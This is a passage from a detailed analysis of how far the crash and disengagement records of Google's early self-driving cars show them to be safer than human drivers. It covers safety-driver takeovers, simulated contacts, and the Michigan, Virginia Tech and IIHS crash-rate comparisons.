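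Shared software lets engineers who find a defect in one car repair it in all of them or take the whole fleet off the road, as Driverless Future argues. That limits the harm from a bad version, but every repair also changes the software, so the past record becomes a weaker guide to the present risk.

### Whether other evidence can shorten the test

Engineers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this knowledge could reduce the test miles needed, using the most pessimistic assumptions that fit it. If engineers start out 90 per cent sure that the car's fatality rate is a hundredth of the human rate, they need 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they start out 10 per cent sure, they need 476 million. The lower figure depends on justifying the initial 90 per cent,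 and Zhao and colleagues call that an unsolved problem for the levels of safety that people want from self-driving cars.

Evidence from minor crashes is easier to gather. Driverless Future argues that a car much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones. It estimates that 745,000 miles without any accident would support a claim about all crashes with 95 per cent confidence. This would also provide some evidence about deaths without hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

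The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how minor and fatal crashes are related. At Kalra and Paddock's rates, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. Driverless Future concedes that the relationship will be different for self-driving cars and says only that it is hard to see why a car with few minor crashes would have many fatal ones. One possible reason is that software can handle everyday traffic very well and still fail in a rare situation that a person would recognise at once. A car that has few minor crashes but fails to detect a lorry across its path once in 50 million miles would have an excellent crash rate but a fatality rate well above that of human drivers.

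Waymo's later record on serious injuries supports the argument. Crashes with a serious injury or a death are even further below the human benchmark than injury crashes in general. Waymo does not yet have enough driverless miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

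## What the safety driver did to the record

A safety driver could step in on almost all of the autonomous miles that Google's cars drove before October 2017, so the crash record from those years belongs to the software and the person together. Leaving aside crashes that a takeover itself causes,

**recorded crash rate = rate at which the software alone would crash × share of those crashes that the safety driver fails to prevent**

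Suppose the software alone would crash once every 30,000 miles and the safety driver prevents nine out of ten of those crashes. The record will show one crash every 300,000 miles, the same as for software that crashes a tenth as often and has no safety driver. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what the safety driver did, and Google released some of that information between 2013 and 2017.

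### Driving style

In October 2013 Urmson presented two analyses of Google's driving data at a robotics conference in Santa Clara, California. PBS NewsHour's *Data shows self-driving Google cars safer than its human-operated counterpart* (2013) reports that the cars accelerated and braked more sharply with a person at the wheel than when they drove themselves, and that they were better at keeping a safe distance from other vehicles in autonomous mode. Oregon Business' *Google cars drive themselves better than people do* adds that the data came from hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads in California and Nevada. Urmson concluded that the car was driving "more smoothly and more safely than our trained professional drivers".

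Those drivers were Google's own staff, driving the same Priuses and Lexuses, so a difference in brakes or engines cannot explain the result. But they were not typical motorists, because Google trained its testers in emergency braking, high-speed lane changes and controlling skids, according to Popular Science's *Google’s Self-Driving Cars*, published the same month. If the training made them safer than most people, the software was being compared with better-than-average drivers. The training could also have made them readier to brake hard. Urmson's comparison did not include ordinary drivers, so it cannot show which effect the training had.

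Google did not publish the data behind the talk. Outsiders could not see how large the differences were, how many miles each side had driven, whether both had driven on the same roads, or what Urmson meant by the "near-collision states" in which the cars spent less time. Anthony Levandowski's commute, described in Popular Science, shows why the choice of roads matters. Levandowski drove the residential streets and the tricky freeway interchanges himself, and the software drove the rest of the freeway. He had his hands on the wheel for 14 minutes of the hour-long trip. Streets and interchanges require more braking and accelerating than a steady freeway lane, whoever is driving. If Google simply compared all its manual miles with all its autonomous ones, the software would look smoother even if it drove no better than the staff.

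Takeovers could bias the comparison in the same direction. When a safety driver takes over and brakes hard for something the software missed, the car is already in manual mode, so the software's mistake appears in the data as harsh braking by a human. Google may have corrected for this and for the difference in roads, but nobody outside the company could check without the data.

Even a fair comparison of driving style would be indirect evidence about crashes, though there are good reasons to expect a connection. A driver who brakes hard has often noticed a hazard late, and at 65 miles per hour each extra second of following distance gives a driver about 95 more feet in which to react. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking events among the "new safety metrics" that companies must report.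 But a regulator's choice of metric does not show that it predicts crashes, and a smooth ride can hide a serious fault, because a car that fails to detect an obstacle does not brake for it. Following distance protects a car only from running into the vehicle ahead, and in most of the crashes that Google disclosed in 2015, another vehicle had run into the back of Google's car.

Levandowski, then the project's business lead, was more cautious than Urmson. Popular Science suggested that half a million miles without a crash might show that the software was already as safe as the average driver. Google did not make that argument in public. Levandowski said this was because the cars had not faced enough challenging situations on their commutes.

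### A serious mistake every 36,000 miles

According to the same article, so-called release versions of the software drove 36,000 miles on average before making a mistake severe enough to require the driver to intervene. The software might mistake a parked truck for a small building, for example, or a mailbox for a child at the roadside. Its internal checks also found a glitch about every 300 miles, though Urmson told an audience in Washington that the vast majority were nothing to worry about because "we've set the bar incredibly low".

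At a rate of one serious mistake per 36,000 miles, the software would have made about eight in the 300,000 miles behind Google's August 2012 claim. The true number was probably higher, since earlier software was presumably worse and not all of it was a release version. The absence of accidents "under computer control" was therefore partly due to the safety drivers.

The figure cannot be turned into a crash rate, because a car's mistake may not cause a crash. The car may brake for a mailbox it mistakes for a child and hit nothing, or mistake a truck for a building and still steer around it. To learn what the safety drivers prevented, Google had to work out what would have happened if they had not intervened.

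### The takeovers that Google had to report

California's testing rules required companies to report two kinds of disengagement: those in which the car detected a failure of its own technology, and those in which the safety driver had to take control immediately for the car to operate safely. Google's first yearly report on disengagements covered 24 September 2014 to 30 November 2015, when its cars drove 424,331 autonomous miles on the state's public roads.

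Google reported 272 disengagements in which the software noticed a fault that could affect safety and handed control to the safety driver with a red light and a chime. *Humans Saved Google’s Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* (Korosec, 2016) reports that the drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond. These disengagements became rarer, from one every 785 miles at the end of 2014 to one every 5,318 miles at the end of 2015.

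Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked on Google's car a few years earlier, went through the causes in *Google releases detailed intervention rates* (2016). The most common, with 119 cases, was a "perception discrepancy", which Templeton took to mean strange sensor data or sensors that disagreed with one another. Another 80 were software discrepancies, and 39 came from hardware. Templeton did not find these numbers alarming, because a car with a backup system can survive a detected fault much as a human driver usually survives a moment's inattention. Templeton worried more about faults that the car does not detect, which reach the report only if the safety driver notices that something is wrong.

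In the second category Google reported 69 takeovers, about one every 6,150 miles. If the cars drove their average 2015 mileage in the last five months, the rate in those months was hardly different, at about one safety takeover every 5,800 miles. Templeton thought the takeovers were becoming more frequent because 29 of them came in those five months, but the cars were also driving more each month than at the start.

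Google left out the other times its drivers took the wheel and did not publish how many there were. Drivers switched off autonomous mode to take a break, swap with a colleague or turn onto a road the car could not handle. Google also told them to take over whenever anything on the road looked dangerous, even if the car seemed to be coping. Templeton defends this instruction because Google would otherwise be testing its cars on schoolchildren crossing the road. But it also means that many takeovers did not prevent an accident.

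### How Google counted the crashes that did not happen

Google replayed the takeovers in a simulator to find out which ones had mattered. Engineers reconstructed each scene from what the car's sensors had recorded before and during the event, let the software keep driving from the point where the safety driver had taken over, and checked whether the simulated car touched anything. A *simulated contact* is a collision in the replay that the safety driver's takeover prevented on the road. Of the 69 safety takeovers, 13 resulted in a simulated contact and 56 did not.

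As with the replayed left turns, the recording does not show how other people would have reacted to the software's driving, so the count depends on what the simulator assumes. If it assumes that road users react quickly, it will miss some collisions, and if it assumes that they never react, it will produce collisions that would not have happened. Google wrote the driving software and the simulator, and judged the results. But a bare count of takeovers would have mixed real dangers with false alarms, and in *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* (2021), Templeton called the replays "probably the right approach". At that time Waymo was still the only company to have explained its method in any detail.

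Press reports differed on how many accidents the safety drivers prevented. The headline of Korosec's article gives 13, while Stanford CIS's *Google says its futuristic self-driving cars needed some old-fashioned human intervention* gives 11. Both numbers come from the same 13 contacts. Two of these were with traffic cones, which the lower number presumably leaves out. Another driver's reckless behaviour caused three others, so Google's car would have been at fault in ten. Autocar Pro's *Google reveals 13 near misses in two months for its self-driving cars* has the right number but wrongly starts the count in September 2015 instead of September 2014.

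The table shows how far the cars drove per simulated contact, depending on which contacts and which months are included. The mileages for the separate periods are Urmson's rounded figures.

| Contacts counted | Number | Miles driven | Miles per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 424,331 | 32,600 |
| All except traffic cones | 11 | 424,331 | 38,600 |
| Only those where Google's car was at fault | 10 | 424,331 | 42,400 |
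| All, last three months or so of 2014 | 8 | 53,000 | 6,600 |
| All, January to November 2015 | 5 | 370,000 | 74,000 |

In Google's simulations, the software alone would have hit something about 31 times per million miles over the whole period. That is roughly five times the rate of real crashes in Google's June 2015 list, which was 5.9 per million autonomous miles, and the simulated contacts would have been in addition to those crashes. By Google's account, the software was not at fault in any of the real crashes. As far as its simulator could tell, the safety drivers had therefore prevented every crash the software would have caused, which kept those crashes out of the record.

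The improvement between 2014 and 2015 is too large to be luck. At a constant rate, one or two of the 13 contacts would have occurred in the 2014 miles, but eight did. Better software is the natural explanation, but easier driving could have contributed. Korosec reports that Urmson warned the number might rise again when the cars moved to denser roads, worse weather or other times of day.

### Human contacts per mile

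Templeton compared Google's numbers with three estimates for American drivers. Police receive reports of about 6 million accidents a year, or one every 500,000 miles. Insurance companies have long estimated twice as many, or one every 250,000 miles. Including unreported kerb strikes and parking-lot touches, drivers may have a contact every 100,000 miles. Only this last estimate is suitable for comparison with simulated contacts, since Google counted even a touched traffic cone.

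By that measure, the software alone would have hit something about three times as often as human drivers over the whole period, and about a third more often in 2015. Templeton called the 2015 rate close to the human level, but noted that the cars drove in easy conditions in California, without snow.

The comparison is rough. The human figure is an informed guess, because nobody had counted the unreported touches, and the figure for the cars rests on only five contacts. Assuming a Poisson distribution, five contacts in 370,000 miles are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about one in 32,000 miles and one in 228,000. The software in 2015 could therefore have had contacts three times as often as human drivers, or half as often.

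Google also reported a stretch of 230,000 miles, from April to November 2015, without any simulated contact. A human driver who averaged one contact every 100,000 miles would have a 10 per cent chance of driving that far without one. Templeton called the stretch cherry-picked. Google chose it after seeing the results, and any long record contains some lucky stretches, so the evidence is weaker than the 10 per cent figure suggests.

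Bryant Walker Smith, who had calculated in 2012 how many miles Google needed, was less impressed than Templeton. In a comment that Stanford CIS quotes, he called the rate of potential collisions "not terribly high, but certainly not trivial" and said that missing data on minor human crashes still made a comparison difficult. Neither claimed that Google's cars had matched human drivers without their safety drivers, and the report doesn't support that claim.

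### Why disengagement rates cannot rank companies

Seven companies filed reports for the first period, and the press soon compared them. The table's first two columns of figures come from Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*, and the last column is their ratio.

| Company | Disengagements | Autonomous miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
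| Google | 341 | 424,331 | 1,244 |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 14,945 | 57 |
| Delphi | 405 | 16,662 | 41 |
| Nissan | 106 | 1,485 | 14 |
| Bosch | 625 | 935 | 1.5 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 967 | 1,337 | 1.4 |
| Tesla | 0 | not stated | none to calculate |

Google was very probably well ahead of Mercedes-Benz, having driven 92 per cent of all the miles in the table, but the 900-fold difference between their scores does not measure by how much. Google reported only the takeovers that it judged relevant to safety, while about half of Mercedes-Benz's were drivers switching the system off by hand, for whatever reason. Bosch did not explain which kind of disengagements it had counted. Delphi tested on highways, where Templeton expected far fewer takeovers than in a city. Tesla has the best possible score, but Templeton presumed that it had reported nothing because it did not regard its system as truly autonomous.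 Templeton also read Volkswagen's report as showing 85 disengagements in about 5,500 miles, so careful readers got different totals from the same documents.

A ranking also gives companies a reason to improve their disengagement rates without improving the car. They can test on easier roads, as the law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road* argues, or discourage their safety drivers from stepping in. The second is dangerous, and Templeton warns that drivers in any doubt should take over without worrying about how it will look in a government report. Rates can also jump for reasons that have little to do with skill. Apple went from about one mile per disengagement to 118 within a year, while driving far fewer miles, according to Claims Journal (2020).

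In February 2019 Waymo (2019) announced that its cars had driven 11,017 miles per disengagement in California the year before, halving its previous disengagement rate, and wrote that the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car was doing. A year later it wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do, as Claims Journal reports. The two statements can be reconciled, because in 2019 Waymo was comparing itself with its own past. A company can learn something from that comparison if it keeps its definitions, roads and instructions to drivers unchanged, but all of these vary between companies.

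Even two figures from the same company may not be comparable. For Chandler, Arizona, Waymo reported around 130,000 miles between takeovers that prevented a contact, far more than the distance between disengagements in its California reports. Templeton thought the two figures probably measured different things. If they measured the same thing, San Francisco's streets would have to be much harder to drive than those of a Phoenix suburb.

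California has since dropped the requirement to report disengagements. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. The industry had collectively opposed extending them. Under the new rules, a company reports a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. This resembles the category in which Google had 272 cases. It is less clear whether takeovers in the other category must be reported. If the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist, and the safety driver brakes in time, a company might decide that nothing malfunctioned, and some of the events that Google once replayed as simulated contacts could go unreported.

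### What the commuters did

Google's safety drivers were trained, and watching the car was their job. In the autumn of 2012 the company also tried the software with volunteers, who were Google employees from outside the team. *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), a post Google wrote before the project was renamed Waymo, describes the trial. The volunteers drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched on the software. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time, ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew that a camera was filming them.

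The volunteers liked the system. One woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. A man who loved driving his sports car, and had scoffed at the idea, was happy to hand over the tedious part of driving. But they broke their promise to watch the road. One of them turned around at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Google concluded that people trust such a system very quickly once they see it work, and then find it difficult to switch back to driving.

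John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, showed reporters some of the recordings in October 2017. People in them napped, put on makeup and used their phones at up to 56 miles per hour (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). Krafcik called the findings "pretty scary" and said that drivers who had lost track of their surroundings found it hard to take over. Waymo dated these recordings to 2013, so they may come from later drives than those in Google's post.

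All of this is anecdotal. Google did not say how many volunteers there were or what share of them stopped paying attention, and it reported no crash that resulted. But the anecdotes are more telling because the volunteers had more reasons to stay alert than a car's owner would. They worked for the company, had promised in writing to watch the road and knew that someone would see the film.

### Why Google gave up on taking turns

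Google had planned to sell the freeway system first. Krafcik said the company had seen it as a quick way to reach the market but decided, a couple of days after the napping incident, to work only on cars that need no human help. Waymo's post gives the further reason that a car that needs a driver is no use to people who cannot drive. Google's public plans seem to have changed more slowly. In October 2013, Popular Science still described a car that would let its owner daydream on the way to work and alert the owner when it needed help, though Google's new safety director, Ron Medford, said the main aim was a car that could operate without the owner.

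Google called the difficulty "the handoff problem". In a study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute that Waymo cites, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In another, which the federal road safety agency NHTSA published in August 2015, some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers 480 to 760 feet in five to eight seconds and about 1,600 feet in 17. It covers 80 feet in the 0.84 seconds that Google's safety drivers took on average. The studies measured different things, and putting a hand on the wheel is quicker than regaining safe control, but the difference is large enough to matter. Even a driver who takes the wheel in time may not know what is going on around the car.

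A longer warning would help if the car could give one. In 2013 Levandowski suggested 10 or 20 seconds. That is feasible when the car approaches the end of its mapped road, because the location is known in advance, but not when a fault is sudden. In the 272 technical failures of 2014 and 2015, Google's software handed over control immediately.

Google's disengagement report shows that the cars required an immediate takeover every 1,244 miles, counting both categories. Templeton estimates that 5,300 miles is about six months of driving, so an owner who used the system for all of it would have had to take over immediately about once every six weeks. Six weeks without trouble is long enough for a driver to come to believe that the car can manage alone.

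Google's crash record could not show that the car it first planned to sell would be safe, or that a car with no driver would be. Trained staff had caught the software's mistakes, and buyers would have caught fewer.

### The carmakers' case for gradual steps

Most carmakers added automation in stages while keeping the driver responsible. Urmson conceded that this was a smaller technical step than Google's approach. It was also far cheaper. According to Popular Science, Google's roof-mounted laser scanner cost $75,000 to $85,000, more than the rest of the car and its equipment combined, while the carmakers used cameras and radar. Mercedes-Benz could therefore offer a system on its 2014 S-class that kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance, when Google had nothing to sell. Years before a driverless car was ready, buyers would get some of the relief that Google's volunteers had described.

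The carmakers knew about the attention problem and thought they could manage it. Mercedes-Benz required drivers to keep both hands on the wheel at all times. Dan Flores, a spokesman for General Motors, said that as cars became more capable the company wanted "the driver to maintain driving expertise". Google's system instead let people take their hands off the wheel and relied on their promise to watch the road. The trial shows that such a promise is unreliable. It does not refute the carmakers' approach, which Google did not test, although a person can hold the wheel and still look at a phone.

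Urmson objected that drivers who rarely drive lose their skill as well as their attention. Templeton told Popular Science that even the best camera and radar systems of 2013 failed to detect a child running into the road 1 or 2 per cent of the time, and that a car that drives alone would have to be many thousands of times more reliable. That failure rate is tolerable in a supervised car only while the supervisor is looking. Small improvements to the system make supervision harder to maintain because they give the driver less reason to look.

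By 2016 Templeton saw a stronger argument for the carmakers, based on how they could gather evidence. Google had to pay a safety driver for every test mile, while Tesla had sold its driver-assistance system to customers, who supervised it without pay and drove far more miles than any test fleet. Templeton had doubted that supervised cars could develop into driverless ones, but he accepted that a maker might prove him wrong by observing no failures in several million miles. The proof would cover only the kind of road on which customers had used the system, so ten million perfect highway miles would not qualify a car for city streets. The maker would also have to record each time an owner took over and work out what the car would have done otherwise, as Google did with its 69 takeovers.

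## Counting crashes: three studies of the same cars

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers at the University of Michigan, Virginia Tech and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) each compared the crashes of Google's cars with those of human drivers. They used largely the same Google car crashes, all with a safety driver on board. The Michigan researchers first put the cars' crash rate at nearly five times the human rate, while the IIHS researchers put it at about a third of the human rate. Most of the difference comes from which crashes each group counted, both for the cars and for human drivers.

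### Crashes that never reach the records

California required Google to report crashes with even slight damage, but human drivers face a higher threshold for reporting a crash to the police, typically $1,000 of damage according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). A scratched bumper would therefore count as a crash for a Google car but usually wouldn't appear in the statistics for human drivers.

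Many crashes above the threshold are also missing from crash databases, either because drivers never report them to the police or because the police reports are never entered. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, cites federal estimates that drivers fail to report 15 per cent of crashes with injuries and that another 9 per cent are reported but never entered. The missing share is higher for crashes that damage only property. Teoh and colleagues cite a later federal estimate that over half of all American crashes in 2019 went unreported, including about a third of those with injuries.

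These estimates are uncertain because they rely on telephone surveys. Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that people may not recall minor crashes from the past year.

Ignoring crashes missing from the human records can make comparisons very misleading. In a 2016 study by Dixit, Chand and Nair, which Goodall reviews, Google's cars had 21.2 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.5 for California's drivers, a rate over forty times higher. The human figure came from the California Highway Patrol, whose records omit the local streets where Google did much of its testing. They also include only crashes that somebody reported and an officer recorded.

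A fair comparison has to count the same kinds of crash for Google's cars and for human drivers. The Michigan researchers added an estimate of the missing crashes to the human count. The IIHS researchers removed the minor crashes from Google's count. The Virginia Tech researchers did both, and also compared Google's cars with volunteers whose cars had recorded their crashes.

### Michigan: every contact counts

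*A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015), published in October 2015, is the earliest of the three comparisons. It covers only Google, Delphi and Audi, because the other seven companies with Californian permits had not disclosed how far their cars drove. Google's cars drove more than 99 per cent of the 1,214,626 autonomous miles and had all 11 crashes, so in practice it is a study of Google. Delphi contributed one trip of about 3,400 miles across the country, and Audi one of about 550 miles from San Francisco to Las Vegas.

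In two of the 11 crashes, the safety driver was taking over just before the collision, and the official reports list the car as in manual mode. The February 2015 collision on El Camino Real fits this description. Schoettle and Sivak counted both crashes as autonomous because the danger developed while the software was driving and nothing suggested that the takeover changed the outcome. They calculated 9.1 crashes per million miles with these two and 7.5 without them.

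The estimate for human drivers started from the 5.7 million crashes that American police recorded in 2013. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles that year, which works out to 1.9 crashes per million miles. The rate for the self-driving cars was 4.8 times as high.

Schoettle and Sivak then adjusted the human rate, using federal estimates that 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 24 per cent of crashes with injuries go unreported. If the records contain only 40 per cent of the property-damage crashes, the true number is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, times the recorded one. For injury crashes the factor is 1.32. Applied to their breakdown of the recorded crashes, this gives

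**adjusted human rate = (1.36 × 2.5) + (0.53 × 1.32) + 0.01 = 4.1 crashes per million miles**

The three terms are crashes with only property damage, crashes with injuries and fatal crashes. The adjustment reduces the ratio from 4.8 to 2.2.

The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 4.5 to 16.3 for the self-driving cars and from 3.5 to 4.7 for human drivers. Because these ranges overlap, Schoettle and Sivak concluded they could not rule out a lower true rate for the self-driving cars. This was cautious, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is statistically significant. Under the Poisson model, a fleet with a true rate of 4.1 would have only about a 1.3 per cent chance of having 11 or more crashes over this distance.

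Differences in counting are a more likely explanation than luck. The adjustment adds crashes that drivers failed to report, but it probably misses most contacts as minor as a mirror brushing a sensor, and Google disclosed contacts that minor. Similarly, Goodall rejects the comparison because Google's figure includes crashes without damage and the human figure does not.

The benchmark also counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Multiplying the adjusted human rate by Bryant Walker Smith's average of 1.7 vehicles per crash gives about 7 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with that rate would have 11 or more crashes about 23 per cent of the time, so this correction alone makes the difference statistically insignificant.

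Driving conditions also differed, and the differences do not all favour one side. The self-driving cars avoided snow, and Schoettle and Sivak did not know how much the cars drove at night. California's roads may also be safer than the national average. But Google drove mainly on local streets, while the national rate includes freeways, which are safer. Counting any unpublished crash-free miles driven by other companies would also lower the crash rate for self-driving cars.

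The severity of the crashes was less alarming than their rate. Four people suffered minor injuries in two of the 11 crashes. That is 3.29 injuries per million miles, compared with 0.77 for human drivers, or 1.02 after adjustment. With so few injuries, however, the true rate for the self-driving cars could be anywhere from 0.90 to 8.42.

Journalists used different figures from the same report. In *Study*, Wieczner (2015) wrote in Fortune that, before adjustment, self-driving cars crashed five times as often as regular ones. Samilton, in *Driverless cars in twice the accidents*, used the adjusted rate and quoted Schoettle as saying "it's a complicated message". Wieczner also wrote that the self-driving cars had a lower fatality rate, because nobody had died. But an average driver would have a 99 per cent chance of covering 1.2 million miles without a death.

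### Virginia Tech: cameras in volunteers' cars

Google had commissioned its own study, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute published on 8 January 2016. *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, by Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, used data from the largest naturalistic driving study in the United States, part of the Second Strategic Highway Research Program. From 2012 to 2014, more than 3,500 volunteers drove their own cars fitted with cameras and motion sensors. The data cover about 3,300 vehicles and 34 million miles. Trained analysts examined the recording when the sensors registered an unusual movement or the driver pressed a button.

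This method does not depend on anyone reporting or remembering a crash, although the sensors could still miss a very light contact. But drivers aged 16 to 24 and over 75 were overrepresented among the volunteers. The younger group made up 37 per cent of volunteers but only 12 per cent of licensed American drivers. Both groups crash more often than other drivers, so Blanco and colleagues weighted each age group by its share of licensed drivers. This lowered the volunteers' overall rate from 26.8 to 20.2 crashes per million miles.

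The analysts also sorted crashes by severity, and Blanco and colleagues applied the same levels to Google's 11 crashes. The table combines the definitions from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016) with the counts in the slides for *Safety on City Streets*, by Blanco, Atwood and colleagues.

| Severity | What it includes | Volunteers' crashes | Of these, known to have a police report | Google's crashes in autonomous mode |
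|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | An airbag deployment, rollover, tow, injury that needs a doctor, or very hard impact | 120 | 34 | 2 |
| Level 2 | At least $1,500 of damage, or a fairly hard impact | 179 | 12 | 2 |
| Level 3 | Contact with little damage, most departures from the road, and risky kerb strikes | 633 | 0 | 7 |

Level 4 covers harmless kerb strikes, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn. Blanco and colleagues left these out because most drivers would not call them crashes. They treated Level 1 and 2 crashes as police-reportable, meaning that a driver would normally be expected to report them. Of the volunteers' 299 police-reportable crashes, only 46 (15 per cent) had a known police report.

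Google's cars had four police-reportable crashes in 1,266,611 miles, or 3.2 per million miles. The national rate of police-recorded crashes was 1.9 per million miles, which Blanco and colleagues raised to 4.2 to account for unreported crashes. The Michigan study used almost the same human benchmark. Google's cars looked worse than people in that study and better in Blanco's because Blanco and colleagues left out the cars' seven minor crashes.

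Whether Google's cars look better or worse than human drivers depends on how many human crashes go unreported. The national rate of 4.2 uses the middle of three estimates. The lowest estimate gives a rate of about 2.8, which makes Google's cars look slightly worse than people, while the highest gives 9.9, which makes them look three times better. In the slides, Blanco and colleagues call the lowest estimate a likely underestimate and the highest a likely overestimate. The national figure also counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles.

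The comparison with the volunteers avoids both problems, because it measures each volunteer's car directly and uses the same severity levels for both sides:

- For police-reportable crashes, the age-adjusted rate was 5.8 per million miles for the volunteers and 3.2 for Google's cars. With only four crashes, the interval for Google runs from 0.9 to 8.1, so the difference could be chance.
- For all three levels together, the rates were 20.2 and 8.7. The intervals, 17.7 to 23.0 for the volunteers and 4.3 to 15.5 for Google's cars, do not overlap.

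Goodall gives a wider interval for Google's overall rate, from 2.6 to 22.8, and therefore calls the evidence weak. But Goodall got that range by adding the limits for the three levels, which overstates the uncertainty of the total.

The statistically firm difference is in minor (Level 3) crashes. Google's cars had 5.5 per million miles, and the volunteers had about 14.4 after adjustment for age. About 60 per cent of the volunteers' minor crashes were road departures. Excluding these would lower their rate to roughly 5.8, close to Google's, assuming the age adjustment does not much change the share of road departures.

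Software that never gets drowsy or distracted may well be better than human drivers at staying on the road, which is a real advantage. In all 11 of Google's crashes, its car had collided with another motor vehicle. That may be because the software never left the road, or because Google did not search its own recordings thoroughly enough to find the times it did. Google would not have had to report a car running over a kerb without damaging anything, while the same event in a volunteer's car could count as Level 3.

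The severity levels are also hard to apply to a car covered in expensive equipment. Goodall tried to use them on later Californian crash reports and gave up. A light knock can cause more than $1,500 of damage if it breaks a sensor, and a complaint of neck pain the next day can move a crash from Level 3 to Level 1 even if the car has no damage. These judgements matter because Google's rate of police-reportable crashes is based on only four crashes. If two of its seven minor crashes belonged in a higher level, the rate would rise from 3.2 to 4.7, above the national estimate of 4.2.

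Virginia Tech titled its press release *National crash rate for conventional vehicles higher than crash rate of self-driving cars*, a firmer claim than these results support. Further down, the university acknowledged that there were too few severe crashes to conclude with strong confidence that human drivers have more of them. RAND similarly concluded from the study that Google's cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage but had not driven far enough to compare injuries or deaths.

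### The Insurance Institute: three crashes

Eric Teoh and David Kidd of IIHS published *Rage against the machine?* in 2017. They read the descriptions of Google's crashes and picked out those that a driver would be legally required to report. Since all of Google's crashes before 2016 had happened in Mountain View, they used that city's police-recorded crash rate as their main human benchmark. Goodall reports that Google's cars had 2.19 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 6.06 for drivers in Mountain View.

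The rate for Google's cars is 64 per cent lower, but it is based on only three crashes. That count follows from Goodall's confidence interval of 0.44 to 6.39 crashes per million miles. The upper limit is 2.9 times the rate of 2.19, and in a Poisson distribution only a count of three gives that ratio. Three crashes at that rate imply about 1.37 million miles of driving.

The interval can be worked out from the count. If a fleet could expect 8.8 crashes over some distance, it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of three or fewer. If it could expect only 0.62, it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of three or more. Average numbers between these two limits are therefore reasonably compatible with three crashes:

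**0.62 ÷ 1.37 = 0.45 and 8.8 ÷ 1.37 = 6.4 crashes per million miles**

This matches the published interval, apart from small differences in method. The human rate of 6.06 falls just inside it, so the difference between the two rates is not statistically significant. The interval for Mountain View's drivers is only 5.93 to 6.18, which implies about 9,000 crashes. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from Google's side, which had only three crashes.

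At the Mountain View rate, drivers would have about 8.3 crashes in 1.37 million miles. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have three or fewer about 3.5 per cent of the time. The usual test also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction, which doubles the figure to about 7 per cent, just above the 5 per cent threshold for significance. With two crashes instead of three, the interval would have ended at 5.3 and the difference would have been significant.

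Whether a crash was police-reportable was a matter of judgement. Blanco and colleagues found four police-reportable crashes by the end of October 2015, but Teoh and Kidd found three over a slightly longer distance. With four crashes, Google's rate would have been 2.9 per million miles, and the upper end of its interval would have been 7.5.

In another respect, the comparison disadvantaged Google, because its three crashes only had to be serious enough to report, while the human crashes also had to appear in police records. Schoettle and Sivak's adjustment for unreported crashes roughly doubles the national rate. If it did the same in Mountain View, the human rate would be about 13 crashes per million miles, well above Google's interval. Some of the added crashes would be too minor to count as police-reportable, so 13 is probably too high, but even a moderate correction would make the difference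 significant. In their 2026 study, the same two researchers and a colleague tried to solve this problem by asking whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash.

Teoh and Kidd also made three less prominent comparisons, with mixed results:

- In one, Google's cars had more police-reportable crashes than human drivers, 4.57 per million miles against 3.59. The interval for Google, 2.09 to 8.68, fits nine crashes in nearly two million miles, so this comparison probably includes much of 2016. The difference was not significant.
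- In another, Google's cars had 9.7 crashes of any severity per million miles, and the volunteers in the naturalistic study had 27.6. This difference was significant, but Goodall notes that Teoh and Kidd appear not to have adjusted for the volunteers' ages.
- Other vehicles ran into the back of Google's cars 7.1 times per million miles, against 2.7 for the volunteers. This difference was significant too, and it went against Google. Who was to blame for such collisions is a separate question.

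### Who paid, and who held the data

Google paid for the Virginia Tech study, which includes a disclaimer that its conclusions are the institute's and not necessarily Google's, according to Carrier Management (2016). The University of Michigan's Sustainable Worldwide Transportation programme sponsored the Michigan study. Insurers fund IIHS, and they benefit when cars crash less, regardless of who makes the cars.

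The IIHS study, which Google did not commission, produced the most favourable of the three main results, so Google's money alone does not explain why its cars compared well with human drivers. In the commissioned study, Blanco and colleagues had a sound reason to separate minor crashes from serious ones, and they published the weaknesses of their result. The sponsorship is mainly a reason to be wary of choices that outsiders cannot check, such as the severity level assigned to each crash. Google gave Virginia Tech video and motion data as well as its written reports, while the other two groups had only written descriptions.

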